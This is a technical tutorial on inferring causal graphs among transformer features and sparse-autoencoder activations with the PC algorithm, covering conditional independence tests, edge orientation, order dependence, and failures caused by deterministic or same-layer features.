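# Inferring causal graphs among neural network features from activations when samples are few

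## Features, activations and causal graphs

Causal discovery is the branch of statistics that infers from data which variables influence which, often without experiments. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew the first path diagrams of causes and effects in the 1920s, and computer programs have searched for causal graphs since about 1990. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) lists applications in biology, where researchers infer which proteins signal to which, and in psychology and finance. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, have begun to apply the same methods to language models. They run a model on a set of prompts, record some of its internal quantities, and try to infer which of these influence which others.

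Researchers usually call such a quantity a feature and its value on a given input its activation. They use the word "feature" loosely. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, find it applied to single neurons, directions in activation space, units of a learned dictionary and nodes of a circuit. Some definitions also require that a feature correspond to a concept a person could name. Drawing a graph does not require this, because any internal variable that yields one number per input can serve as a node.

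### From prompts to a table of activations

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers at each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a channel that all layers share. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, in two steps. Attention moves information between token positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. With hₗ for the residual stream after layer l:

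h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll these equations to show that the stream at any layer is the sum of the tokens' initial embedding and everything the attention and MLP steps have added so far. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) Within one forward pass (one run of the network on one input), computation therefore goes in one direction, so a feature in layer 10 cannot influence a feature in layer 3. Influence can also skip layers, because what layer 3 adds to the stream remains there for layer 10 to use unless a layer in between cancels it.

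The simplest feature to record is a neuron, one unit in the hidden layer of an MLP. An ideal neuron would, for example, activate strongly on the word "blue", stay near zero elsewhere, and shift the output towards blue things when a researcher increases its activation. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning they activate strongly on several seemingly unrelated concepts. A graph of such neurons is hard to interpret even if every arrow is correct.

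A direction is a more flexible choice. The researcher picks a vector v and uses the dot product v·h as the activation. Barez and colleagues cite a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but they caution that the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply directions in bulk. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, write its encoder and decoder as

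z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the network's own vector, with d entries, and z is the list of feature activations, with D entries, where D is much larger than d. Column i of W_dec is the direction that belongs to feature i, and zᵢ is that feature's activation. The function σ produces the zeros. In the basic design it replaces every negative value with zero; a JumpReLU SAE zeroes everything at or below a threshold that it learns for each feature; a top-k SAE keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest. In the original form, training minimises

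‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large body of text. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The λ term charges for the total size of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero and, as a side effect, makes the remaining ones smaller than they should be.

No SAE reconstructs its input perfectly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, keep the remainder h − ĥ as an explicit error term because it carries information that the network uses and the dictionary misses. The dictionary is also not unique. Joshi and colleagues point out that training yields a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the activations well, but does not rule out another set that does so equally well. The choice of SAE therefore determines which variables the graph can contain before any causal analysis.

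Running n prompts and recording p features gives a table with n rows and p columns. A transformer produces activations at every token position, so the researcher has to reduce each feature's activations on a prompt to one number, for instance the value at the last token or the sum over all tokens. Giving each token its own row makes a longer table, but tokens in one prompt share their context and are not independent samples, so n is normally the number of prompts.

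Such a table usually has many more columns than rows. Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, with 64 times as many features as the vector has entries. A vector of 512 numbers therefore gives 32,768 columns from a single point in the network, while a researcher who studies one behaviour may have only a few hundred prompts that show it. The table also consists mostly of zeros. A feature's firing rate is the share of samples on which it is not zero, so a feature with a firing rate of 1% has about five non-zero entries in 500 rows. According to Barez and colleagues, up to 10–50% of the features in a poorly tuned SAE never or almost never activate, so their columns hold little or no information.

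### What three features can reveal

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) consists of nodes and arrows that never form a loop. In a causal DAG the nodes are variables and an arrow from X to Z states that X influences Z directly, by a route that does not pass through the other variables in the graph. X is then a parent of Z, and everything that can be reached from X by following arrows is a descendant of X. Each variable has its own equation,

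Xⱼ = fⱼ(parents of Xⱼ, Uⱼ)

where the noise term Uⱼ stands for all influences from outside the graph. An intervention replaces one of these equations, for example with a fixed value, and leaves the others alone.

A neural network's computational graph has a node for every operation. A causal graph over p recorded features is much coarser, because one arrow can represent thousands of multiplications and can include influence that passes through unrecorded features.

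Three features are enough to show what recordings can and cannot settle. Suppose that X influences Z and Z influences Y, a chain:

X = U_X,  Z = X + U_Z,  Y = Z + U_Y

with independent noise terms of variance 1. X and Y have a correlation of 0.58, because a high X raises Z and a high Z raises Y. Among prompts with the same value of Z, however, Y varies only through U_Y, which has nothing to do with X. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, written X ⊥ Y | Z.

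Suppose instead that the graph is a fork, in which Z influences both X and Y. Let Z have variance 2, let X be half of Z plus noise of variance ½, and let Y be Z plus noise of variance 1. The correlation between X and Y is again 0.58, and it again disappears once Z is known. Every variance and covariance matches the chain's. If all the noise is Gaussian, the two models generate exactly the same distribution, so we cannot tell them apart however many samples we collect.

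A collider behaves differently, because conditioning on it can create a correlation. Let X, Y and U_Z be independent with variance 1, and let Z = X + Y + U_Z. X and Y are uncorrelated, but among prompts with the same value of Z, a high X tends to go with a low Y, since the two must add up to roughly the same total. Their correlation given Z is −0.5.

| Structure | X and Y, ignoring Z | X and Y, given Z |
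|---|---|---|
| Chain, X → Z → Y | dependent | independent |
| Fork, X ← Z → Y | dependent | independent |
| Collider, X → Z ← Y | independent | dependent |

"Given Z" means that the researcher compares rows of the table in which Z has the same value. This differs from setting Z in the network.

The d-separation rule extends this pattern to graphs of any size. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, state it using paths, which may follow arrows in either direction. A path between two variables is active given a conditioning set S if every collider on the path is in S or has a descendant in S, and every other node between the two variables is outside S. If no path between two variables is active, S d-separates them, and the graph implies that they are independent given S. Suppose the collider Z above also has an arrow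 to a fourth feature, W. Then Z d-separates X from W because it blocks the only path between them. Conditioning on W makes X and Y dependent, as conditioning on Z does, because W carries information about Z.

Two DAGs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. The chain, the fork and the reversed chain X ← Z ← Y are equivalent, and the collider is equivalent to none of them. Verma and Pearl (1990) showed in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton (the edges without their arrowheads) and the same unshielded colliders (colliders whose two parents have no edge between them), so equivalence can be checked without listing all the independences. A completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG) represents a whole equivalence class. It has an arrow where the edge has the same direction in every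 member of the class and a plain line where the direction varies, so the chain and the fork both appear as X — Z — Y.

The direction of an undecided line can change the effect of an intervention. In the numerical example, raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit on average if the true graph is the chain, but leaves Y unchanged if it is the fork. Information beyond conditional independence can sometimes determine the direction. Ni reviews methods that use the shape of non-Gaussian noise, but a transformer's order of computation is simpler to use. If X is in layer 3 and Z is in layer 5, an arrow from Z to X is impossible, which rules out both the fork and the reversed chain. Yin and colleagues build this ordering into their method.

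### Why use recordings when intervention is possible

A researcher with access to a network's internals can set X to a chosen value, run the rest of the computation and see whether Y changes, whereas a biologist often cannot intervene on a cell at will. Intervening also gives better evidence than recording activations. Joshi and colleagues argue that recordings only support claims about association, while interventions support claims about what an edit changes.

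Researchers work from recordings because this takes less computation than testing edges directly. One forward pass gives the activation of every feature, so recording 200 prompts takes 200 passes. A direct test of an edge takes at least one further pass per prompt, in which the researcher sets X, holds the intermediate features at their recorded values and reads Y. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so testing them all on 200 prompts would take about 100 million passes. The number of independence tests also grows with the number of pairs, but each test only requires arithmetic on activations that are already stored.

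Some interventions need less computation, which narrows the gap between interventions and recordings. If a researcher wants only the total effect of X, through all routes, a single pass with X changed shows its effect on every later feature, and the number of passes per prompt falls to 1,000. Marks and colleagues use gradients to approximate the effect of every feature on one measure of the output with two forward passes and one backward pass. They found the approximation accurate for most SAE features, but it underestimates effects in the earliest layers, so they switched to a version that takes more computation to correct for that. Statistical methods can also be computationally demanding. In the regression that Yin and colleagues propose, the computation grows with the square of the dictionary size, and two layers with 32,768 features each have more than a billion possible edges between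 them. Recordings save the most computation when the aim is to map direct influences among many features, and the resulting map can then serve as a shortlist for interventions.

### Assumptions and families of method

An arrow inferred from recordings is a claim about intervention that rests on evidence of association. Constraint-based discovery, which builds graphs from tests of conditional independence, bridges the difference with six assumptions:

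- **Causal Markov condition:** given its parents, each variable is independent of everything that is not its descendant.
- **Faithfulness:** every independence in the data follows from the graph, and none arises by accident, as when two routes of influence cancel exactly.
- **Causal sufficiency:** every common cause of the measured variables is itself among the measured variables.
- **Acyclicity:** no variable influences itself through a loop.
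- **Independent samples:** the rows of the table are independent draws from one distribution.
- **Correct test decisions:** each test reaches the verdict that unlimited data would give.

Several of these assumptions fit activations poorly, partly because a network computes activations deterministically from its input. Averin and colleagues consider correct test decisions the most fragile assumption in practice, but also the one analysts can do most about, through their choice of test, significance level and sample size. Wrongly finding dependence leaves a false edge in the graph, while wrongly finding independence removes a true edge and can also cause errors in the direction of arrows elsewhere.

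Researchers use three families of methods to learn graphs from a table of activations. Score-based and optimisation methods search for the graph that best fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) applies one such method, DAGMA, to SAE features. DAGMA replaces the ban on loops in the graph with a smooth penalty. Sparse regression, which Yin and colleagues use, predicts each feature from those computed before it, under a penalty that forces most coefficients to zero, and treats the nonzero coefficients as edges. Constraint-based methods, of which the PC algorithm is the standard example, start with an edge between every pair of features and delete an edge if the two features are independent given some set of other features.

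## How the PC algorithm builds a graph

The PC algorithm turns a table of activations into a CPDAG. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published it in 1991, and it is named after their first initials. It improved on an exhaustive method called SGS, which tests every pair of variables given every subset of the others. With 1,000 features, each pair has 2⁹⁹⁸ subsets. Yu, Li and Liu (2016) point out in *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* that SGS is also unreliable when samples are few. If all tests are correct, PC produces the same graph as SGS with far fewer tests. It starts with the smallest conditioning sets and conditions only on neighbours, meaning features that still share an edge with one member of the pair.

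### Deleting edges round by round

PC starts from a complete graph, in which a plain line joins every pair of features. In round 0 it tests each pair without conditioning on anything and deletes the line if the test does not detect a dependence. In round 1 it tests each pair X and Y that still has a line, given one other feature that is currently a neighbour of X or of Y. Round 2 uses sets of two neighbours of X or two neighbours of Y, round 3 uses sets of three, and so on. Whenever PC deletes a line, it stores the conditioning set that led to the deletion as the pair's separating set. The rounds end when no feature has enough neighbours left to form a set of the next size.

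Conditioning on neighbours is enough because, if two variables X and Y in a DAG have no edge between them, some set of X's neighbours or some set of Y's neighbours d-separates them. *A fast PC algorithm for high dimensional causal discovery with multi-core PCs* (Le, Hoang and colleagues, 2015) describes this fact as the theoretical foundation of PC. The parents of X or the parents of Y always form such a set. As long as every test is correct, PC never deletes a true edge, so the parents remain among the current neighbours and PC eventually tests a set that d-separates X and Y.

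Wrongly deleting one edge can lead PC to keep a false edge elsewhere in the graph. If PC deletes the edge between X and its parent Z, it no longer includes Z when it picks conditioning sets from X's neighbours. A false edge that only conditioning on Z would have removed may then stay in the graph.

### The Fisher z test

PC works with any test of conditional independence. For continuous data the usual choice is the Fisher z test, which uses partial correlations. To obtain the partial correlation of X and Y given a set S, we subtract from X its best linear prediction from S, do the same for Y, and correlate what is left. If S contains one feature Z, the result depends only on the three ordinary correlations:

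ρ_XY·Z = (ρ_XY − ρ_XZ ρ_ZY) / √((1 − ρ_XZ²)(1 − ρ_ZY²))

The product ρ_XZ ρ_ZY in the numerator is the correlation X and Y would have if Z accounted for all of it. For larger sets, we apply the same formula repeatedly, adding one feature at a time. To add Z, we replace each correlation on the right-hand side with the partial correlation given the features already in the set.

With Gaussian data, a partial correlation of zero and conditional independence are the same thing. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2007), in *Estimating High-Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs with the PC-Algorithm*, therefore let PC decide on the basis of

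z = √(n − |S| − 3) · arctanh(r_XY·S)

where r is the partial correlation in the sample, |S| is the number of features in the conditioning set, and arctanh(r) = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). If X and Y are independent given S, z approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At a significance level of α = 0.01, the test rejects independence when z is above 2.58 or below −2.58. With 100 samples and an empty conditioning set, this takes a sample correlation of about 0.26.

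Each test needs only |S| + 2 columns of the table, so PC can run when there are more features than samples. A method that conditions each partial correlation on all p − 2 other features fails when p is larger than n, because the linear predictions then fit the sample perfectly and leave no residuals to correlate.

### Why a failed test deletes an edge

PC deletes the edge between X and Y whenever a test fails to reject the null hypothesis that X and Y are independent given S. It therefore treats a failure to reject as proof of independence. In most research that result is inconclusive, because the effect may be absent or the sample may be too small to show it. Malinsky (2024), in *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection*, objects that the procedure amounts to repeatedly "accepting the null" in tests that may have low power. PC never restores a deleted edge, so a true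 edge stays in the graph only if every test PC runs on it rejects independence.

A stricter significance level, such as 0.001, makes independence harder to reject, so PC deletes more edges and returns a sparser graph. Few of the remaining edges are false, but many true edges are missing. Malinsky notes that in simulations PC often returns fewer than 10% false edges at a suitable level, but that keeping the number of missed edges low is difficult. Raising the level reduces missed edges somewhat but adds false ones. The level controls only how often a test wrongly rejects independence, so it gives no guarantee about missed edges.

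How much this matters depends on what the graph is for. In genetics, researchers often use a learned graph to choose a few promising genes for experiments. A false edge can waste an experiment, while a missed edge loses one candidate among many. For an epidemiologist who uses the graph to decide which variables to adjust for, a missing edge can lead to the wrong adjustment and a biased estimate. For this second use, Malinsky proposes changing the null hypothesis to say that the dependence is larger than a threshold chosen by the user. PC then deletes an edge only when the test rejects that hypothesis. A feature graph used as a shortlist for interventions resembles the genetics case, so the standard test suits it better, provided that nobody reads a missing edge as evidence that one feature does not influence another.

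### Two examples with 100 samples

Take the chain X → Z → Y, with correlations of 0.6 between X and Z, 0.5 between Z and Y, and 0.30 between X and Y. To keep chance out of the example, let the correlations in the sample equal the true ones. With n = 100 and α = 0.01, PC runs six tests:

| Round | Pair | Given | Correlation | z | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X, Z | nothing | 0.60 | 6.83 | keep |
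| 0 | Z, Y | nothing | 0.50 | 5.41 | keep |
| 0 | X, Y | nothing | 0.30 | 3.05 | keep |
| 1 | X, Y | Z | 0 | 0 | delete, store {Z} |
| 1 | X, Z | Y | 0.54 | 5.98 | keep |
| 1 | Z, Y | X | 0.42 | 4.38 | keep |

The X–Y edge survives round 0 because X and Y are dependent. PC deletes it in round 1 because the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0. No pair has two further neighbours to condition on, so the rounds end with the correct skeleton, X — Z — Y. In a real dataset the partial correlation would not be exactly zero, and in about 1% of datasets it would be large enough for PC to keep the false X–Y edge. The margin in round 0 is narrow. With 30 samples instead of 100, z would be 1.61 and PC would delete the X–Y edge before conditioning on Z.

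Another example is the collider P → R ← Q, with correlations of 0.5 between P and R, 0.5 between Q and R, and 0 between P and Q. Round 0 deletes the P–Q edge and stores the empty set as its separating set. Each of the other two edges has a z of 5.41 in round 0 and 6.45 in round 1, so both stay.

PC never tests P and Q given R, because their edge has already gone. If it did, it would find a partial correlation of

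(0 − 0.5 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.25)) = −0.33

with a z of −3.40, and would conclude that P and Q are dependent. This is why PC starts with small conditioning sets and accepts any separating set it finds. A method that conditions on all other features at once would join P and Q, although neither influences the other. Kalisch and Bühlmann make the same point about graphs in general. The skeleton of a DAG never has more edges than the graph one gets by conditioning on everything else, and often it has fewer.

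### Finding directions

PC looks for colliders by checking every unshielded triple, which is a set of three features X — Z — Y with no edge between X and Y. If Z is not in the separating set of X and Y, PC draws X → Z ← Y. Otherwise it leaves both edges undirected for now. This rule follows from d-separation, because every set that separates X and Y contains Z if the triple is a chain or a fork, and none does if Z is a collider.

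In the chain above, PC draws no arrowheads because Z is in the set it stored for X and Y. In the collider, PC stored the empty set for P and Q. Since R is not in that set, PC draws P → R ← Q.

These arrowheads can settle further lines. PC applies a set of rules due to Christopher Meek, each of which rules out one direction because it would create a loop or a collider that the previous step would have found:

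- Rule 1: if X → Z — Y, and X and Y have no edge, draw Z → Y. The opposite direction would make Z a new unshielded collider.
- Rule 2: if X — Y and also X → Z → Y, draw X → Y. The opposite direction would close a loop.
- Rule 3: if X — Y, X — V → Y and X — W → Y, and V and W have no edge, draw X → Y. With Y → X, avoiding loops would require V → X and W → X, which makes X a new unshielded collider.
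- Rule 4: if X — Y and V → W → Y, X has plain lines to both V and W, and V and Y have no edge, draw X → Y. With Y → X, avoiding loops would require V → X, and V → X ← Y would be a new unshielded collider.

Rule 1 applies if we add a feature T that R influences, with a correlation of 0.6 between R and T. P and T then have a correlation of 0.30, as do Q and T. PC removes the edges P — T and Q — T in round 1, with {R} as the separating set for both. R is therefore not a collider between P and T, and P → R already has its arrowhead, so Rule 1 gives R → T. PC can find this direction from recordings alone because R has two independent causes in the table. The X — Z — Y chain contains no collider, so the rules have no arrowhead to start from.

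Meek (2013, first published in 1995) proved in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge* that the rules are sound and complete. Starting from the correct skeleton and colliders, Rules 1 to 3 find every direction that all the equivalent DAGs share, and no others. Rule 4 is needed only when the researcher adds directions from outside knowledge. *Do we become wiser with time?* (2023), which deals with variables in ordered tiers, calls the resulting graph an MPDAG to distinguish it from a CPDAG. The layers of a transformer are tiers of this kind. Averin and colleagues found that all six software libraries they compared accept prior knowledge in their versions of PC, so a researcher can enter the layer order directly.

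The whole procedure, with c for the critical value (2.58 at α = 0.01), is as follows:

```
Input: table of n samples and p features; critical value c

Join every pair of features with a plain line.
For size = 0, 1, 2, ...
    For each ordered pair (X, Y) with a line between them:
        For each set S of that size among the neighbours of X, without Y:
            If sqrt(n - size - 3) * |arctanh(r_XY.S)| <= c:
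                delete the line X - Y
                store S as the separating set of X and Y
                go to the next pair
    Stop when no X has enough neighbours for a larger set.

For each X - Z - Y with no line between X and Y:
    If Z is not in the separating set of X and Y:
        draw X -> Z <- Y

Apply Meek's rules until they add no more arrowheads.
Output: the graph
```

### How the number of tests grows

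Round 0 tests every pair of features once. The number of tests in later rounds depends on how many edges remain. If each of 1,000 features has 20 neighbours after round 0, 10,000 edges are left. Each edge needs at most 38 tests in round 1, one for each of the 19 other neighbours of each of its two features, which makes at most 380,000 tests. If round 0 deletes nothing, round 1 takes almost 500 million tests.

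PC's running time depends more on the largest number of neighbours than on the number of features, p. A feature that keeps k neighbours while PC runs has 2^(k−1) possible conditioning sets, of all sizes, for each of its edges. This is 512 sets for k = 10 and 524,288 for k = 20. In a preprint of their paper, Kalisch and Bühlmann bound the worst case by a power of p, with an exponent that rises with q, the largest number of neighbours in the true graph. They estimate that PC can handle even the worst case for large p if q is no more than about 3. Most graphs need less computation, and they were able to run PC on some in which individual variables had up to 30 neighbours.

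Spirtes and Glymour tested PC on a linear version of ALARM, a network with 37 variables and 46 edges. With 20,000 samples, their program took less than ten seconds on a workstation of the time. It got fewer than 8% of the undirected edges wrong, and 14% of the directions. These error rates are encouraging, but the test had about 540 samples per variable, while a table of feature activations often has fewer than one.

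### Order dependence and PC-stable

The order of the columns in the table doesn't affect PC's output when the tests are perfect, but with real data it can change the output a lot, because each deletion immediately changes which conditioning sets are available for the next pair. Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, illustrate this with five variables, here A to E. In the true graph every pair has an edge except A–B and B–D, and the set {A, C} separates B from D. PC correctly deletes A–B in round 0. In round 2 one test wrongly finds C and D independent given {A, E}.

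Suppose PC tests B–D first. It conditions on {A, C}, which are both neighbours of D, and correctly deletes the edge. It then wrongly deletes C–D, so the skeleton has one error. If PC tests C–D first, it wrongly deletes that edge, and C is no longer a neighbour of D. PC already deleted A–B in round 0, so neither B nor D now has both A and C as neighbours, and PC never tests B and D given {A, C}. The false edge B–D stays, and the skeleton has two errors.

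PC-stable, Colombo and Maathuis's fix, lists every feature's neighbours at the start of each round and takes all of that round's conditioning sets from the list, so deletions don't affect the conditioning sets until the next round. In the example, PC-stable deletes both edges whichever it tests first. It makes the skeleton independent of the order but cannot correct a wrong test, so the C–D edge is still missing. According to Malinsky, PC-stable has become the standard version.

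The repair requires more computation because the lists are longer when deletions don't take effect at once. Le and colleagues ran PC-stable on a gene-expression dataset with 1,643 variables and 805 samples, and it had not finished after 24 hours. But tests within a round no longer depend on one another, so several processors can share them. Le and colleagues' parallel version finished in about 12 hours on four processor cores and in less than six on eight.

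A yeast dataset with 5,361 genes and only 63 samples shows how much the order of variables can matter in practice. Colombo and Maathuis ran the original PC on it with the genes in 25 random orders. Each run gave a skeleton of roughly 5,000 edges, of which about 1,500 appeared in every run, another 1,500 in at least half of the runs, and about 2,000 in half or fewer. They also used the graphs to rank pairs of genes by estimated causal effect size, and compared the rankings with the results of single-gene knockout experiments. A previously published ranking from the same data had done significantly better than chance. Some of the new orders gave much better rankings than the published one, while others did no better than chance. Feature tables often have a similar ratio of features to samples, and the order of features in an SAE dictionary is arbitrary, so a graph from the original PC should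 at least be checked by rerunning the algorithm with shuffled columns.

PC-stable makes the skeleton independent of the order of testing, but the edge directions can still depend on it. X and Y can have several separating sets, and PC stores whichever it finds first. If a wrong test result makes a set without Z appear to separate X and Y, the order of testing decides whether PC stores that set and draws a false collider at Z. Conservative PC tests all the available sets and leaves the triple X–Z–Y undecided unless Z is in all the separating sets or in none of them. Colombo and Maathuis found that this often leaves very few triples decided, and proposed a majority rule instead, which draws a collider if Z is in fewer than half of the separating sets.

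Collider decisions can also contradict each other. In a skeleton A — B — C — D, test errors can make both B and C look like colliders, so the line between them would have to point both ways. Some programs keep the arrowhead they drew last, so the order matters again. Others draw a two-headed arrow, B ↔ C. In PC's output this arrow only marks a conflict between tests, but it has a causal meaning in the output of FCI, a related algorithm that allows for unmeasured common causes. Malinsky notes that when such conflicts occur, the resulting graph may not be a valid CPDAG.

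### Reading the result

If PC's output is a valid CPDAG, its arrows and plain lines describe an equivalence class of DAGs. A plain line means that the direction is undetermined, not that the two features influence each other. Neighbouring lines cannot always be directed independently, since the two lines in X — Z — Y cannot both point at Z.

None of the marks shows the size or sign of an influence. To estimate an effect, one has to calculate it from the data separately for each DAG that the CPDAG allows. Colombo and Maathuis did this for the yeast genes with IDA and ranked the pairs by their smallest effect across the DAGs. For the chain with correlations of 0.6 and 0.5, the effect of X on Y is 0.30 standard deviations under X → Z → Y but zero under the fork and the reversed chain, so the smallest effect is zero even though PC has made no mistake. If the layer order puts X before Z, the first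 edge becomes X → Z, Rule 1 then gives Z → Y, and only 0.30 remains.

Arrows also depend on which features are in the table. Adding a feature W that lies between X and Z can replace X → Z with X → W → Z, and each graph is correct for its own set of variables. PC removes the edge between two features when the test detects no dependence between them after conditioning on some set of other features. A missing edge is therefore evidence against a direct influence only to the extent that the test had the power to detect one.

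The arrows in PC's output are less reliable than the edges. PC does all its statistical testing while deleting edges, then applies fixed rules to the results to orient the edges that remain, so one wrong separating set can cause wrong arrowheads across a large part of the graph. Kalisch and Bühlmann conclude that with many variables and few samples the CPDAG is harder to recover than the skeleton, and they suggest estimating only the skeleton when recovering the full CPDAG seems unrealistic. Missing arrows matter less for features in different layers, since the layer order supplies many of the directions.

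## What an edge between two features can mean

Suppose PC returns an edge between feature A, which activates on text about rain, and feature B, which activates on text about umbrellas. A researcher might take this edge as support for any of three claims:

| Claim | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence in the forward pass | While the network processes a prompt, the value of A affects the value of B | Set A to another value during the run and see whether B changes |
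| Dependence over a prompt set | In prompts like these, A helps to predict B even when other recorded features are known | Record new prompts from the same source |
| Causation in the world the text describes | Rain leads people to carry umbrellas | Study people and the weather |

The PC algorithm only tests whether features are dependent across the prompts. We can infer influence within the network from that dependence only if PC's assumptions hold, and a transformer violates several of them.

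### Features in the same layer

If A and B come from one SAE at one layer, neither can influence the other within a forward pass. A ReLU or JumpReLU SAE computes every feature separately from the same vector h:

zᵢ = σ(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is row i of W_enc. The value of A does not appear in the formula for B. Neurons in one MLP layer also share a single input vector. Attention does move information between token positions, but what it adds in layer l depends only on vectors from layer l − 1. An activation can therefore affect only later layers, at the same or later positions, and averaging over positions does not open a new route. "Same layer" here means the same point in the computation, so a feature of a layer's attention output can still influence a feature of its MLP output.

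If a researcher adds A's decoder direction d_A to h and runs the encoder again, B's value before σ changes by w_B · d_A. This change depends only on the SAE's weights and would be the same in a network that never used h, so it doesn't contradict the previous point, though it can seem to.

Features in one layer can still be strongly dependent, most obviously because they have common causes. A weather feature in layer 3 can raise both the rain feature and the umbrella feature in layer 12. Overlap between encoder directions adds to the dependence, and some overlap is unavoidable because the dictionary has many more features than the activation vector h has entries. If Σ is the covariance matrix of h over the prompts, the covariance of A and B before the nonlinearity σ is w_AᵀΣw_B, where w_A and w_B are their encoder directions. If the entries of h were uncorrelated and had equal variances, the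 correlation would be the cosine of the angle between w_A and w_B. A cosine of 0.3 would then be enough for an edge with 100 samples, since the Fisher z test at α = 0.01 requires a correlation of about 0.26.

In a top-k SAE, features also compete, because only k can be active at once. If all D features were equally likely to be active, the on/off states of any two would have a correlation of −1/(D − 1). For 256 features this is −0.004, which is too small to matter, but competition can be much stronger between two features that often rank near the cutoff on the same inputs. This competition happens inside the SAE, after the network has computed h, so it is not influence in the network either.

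*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* presents a directed graph over 64 features of a top-k SAE, all from layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, and interprets the arrows as causal dependencies between concepts. Because the features all come from one layer, none of these arrows can describe influence within a forward pass. This problem is more basic than the limitation the paper lists, which is that reasoning probably spans several layers.

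An edge between two features can describe how concepts occur together in text. For example, features for rain and umbrellas may share an edge because texts that mention one tend to mention the other. This is a reasonable use of the method, but it gives the arrows no causal meaning. They are one way to represent a joint distribution, and they do not predict what happens to one feature when someone edits the other.

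Features in one layer can also influence each other through generated tokens. If feature A makes the model write "rain", that word becomes part of the input and can activate feature B in the same layer at a later position. Finding this influence requires separate columns for each feature's activations at earlier and later positions. Averaging over all positions mixes A's effect on B with B's effect on A, so the true graph over the averaged features may contain a loop, which the PC algorithm does not allow. If the model only processes a fixed prompt, there are no generated tokens to explain a dependence between A and B.

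### When one feature determines another

Features in different layers can influence each other, but PC may miss the influence because the network adds no randomness. Joshi and colleagues define activations recursively, with a⁽⁰⁾ as the input and a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) for each later layer, and include no noise term. Yin and colleagues point out that running the same prompt twice gives the same activations. All the variation in the table therefore comes from the choice of prompts. The noise term Uⱼ in a feature's equation can only represent differences between prompts that affect the feature through routes outside the graph, and it would be zero if the table contained everything the feature depends on.

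PC can fail in that case. Take the chain A → B → C with

B = 2A,  C = B + U_C

Once B is known, A carries no further information about C, so PC correctly deletes the edge A–C. But A also determines B, so B is constant among prompts with the same value of A. A constant is independent of everything, so B and C are independent given A, and PC deletes the true edge B–C as well. C is left with no edges, although it depends on both A and B. More data would not help, because the independence holds in the true distribution. It violates faithfulness, since A does not d-separate B from C in the graph. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) uses an example of this kind to show that PC is not sound when some relationships are deterministic.

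If B = 2A, no method can tell from recordings whether C depends on A or on B, because each can be calculated from the other. If B is instead 1 when A is positive and 0 otherwise, the recordings can distinguish the two, because C then depends on A only through A's sign, which is B. PC would still delete the B–C edge, even with a perfect independence test, because A determines B.

Exact copies may be rare among features, but near-copies cause similar trouble. The residual stream carries information forward, so a feature in layer 10 can have a near-copy in layer 11. Suppose that in the chain A → B → C, A and B have a correlation of 0.99, and B and C a correlation of 0.5. The partial correlation of B and C given A is then 0.08. Faithfulness holds because this is not zero. But even if the sample correlations equalled the true ones, z would be only about 0.8 with 100 prompts, and PC would delete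 the edge between B and C. For z to reach 2.58, PC would need about 1,000 prompts.

*Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) describes the same problem in Earth science, where measurements at neighbouring points on a grid can be almost identical. Faithfulness may hold between whole vectors even when it fails among their components. This suggests treating a group of nearly identical features as a single node, although we then wouldn't know which of them is responsible for an edge.

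In *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2024) ran PC with the Fisher z test on 3,000 US census records with five variables, including annual income and the same income multiplied by a constant. PC connected the two income variables only to each other, so income appeared unrelated to age, sex and occupation. The true graph is unknown, but this result is hard to believe.

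Li and colleagues show that determinism violates faithfulness in two ways. The conditioning set may determine one of the two variables being tested, as A determines B above, or it may determine another set that separates them. In the second case the pair has no edge anyway, but PC can store the wrong separating set and then use it to look for colliders.

One remedy is to search for the graph with the fewest edges that still satisfies the Markov condition, instead of relying on each independence separately. With unlimited data, an exact search finds the true equivalence class if no other class that satisfies the condition has so few edges. Exact search takes a lot of computation, although Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Causal Discovery with Improved Exact Search and Weaker Assumptions*, scaled it to hundreds of variables for linear Gaussian data. Li and colleagues' method, DGES,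 reduces the computation by finding clusters of variables with deterministic relations, then running a faster greedy search on the whole graph and an exact search only on the clusters and their neighbours. On the census data, DGES kept edges from the two income variables to occupation, sex and age.

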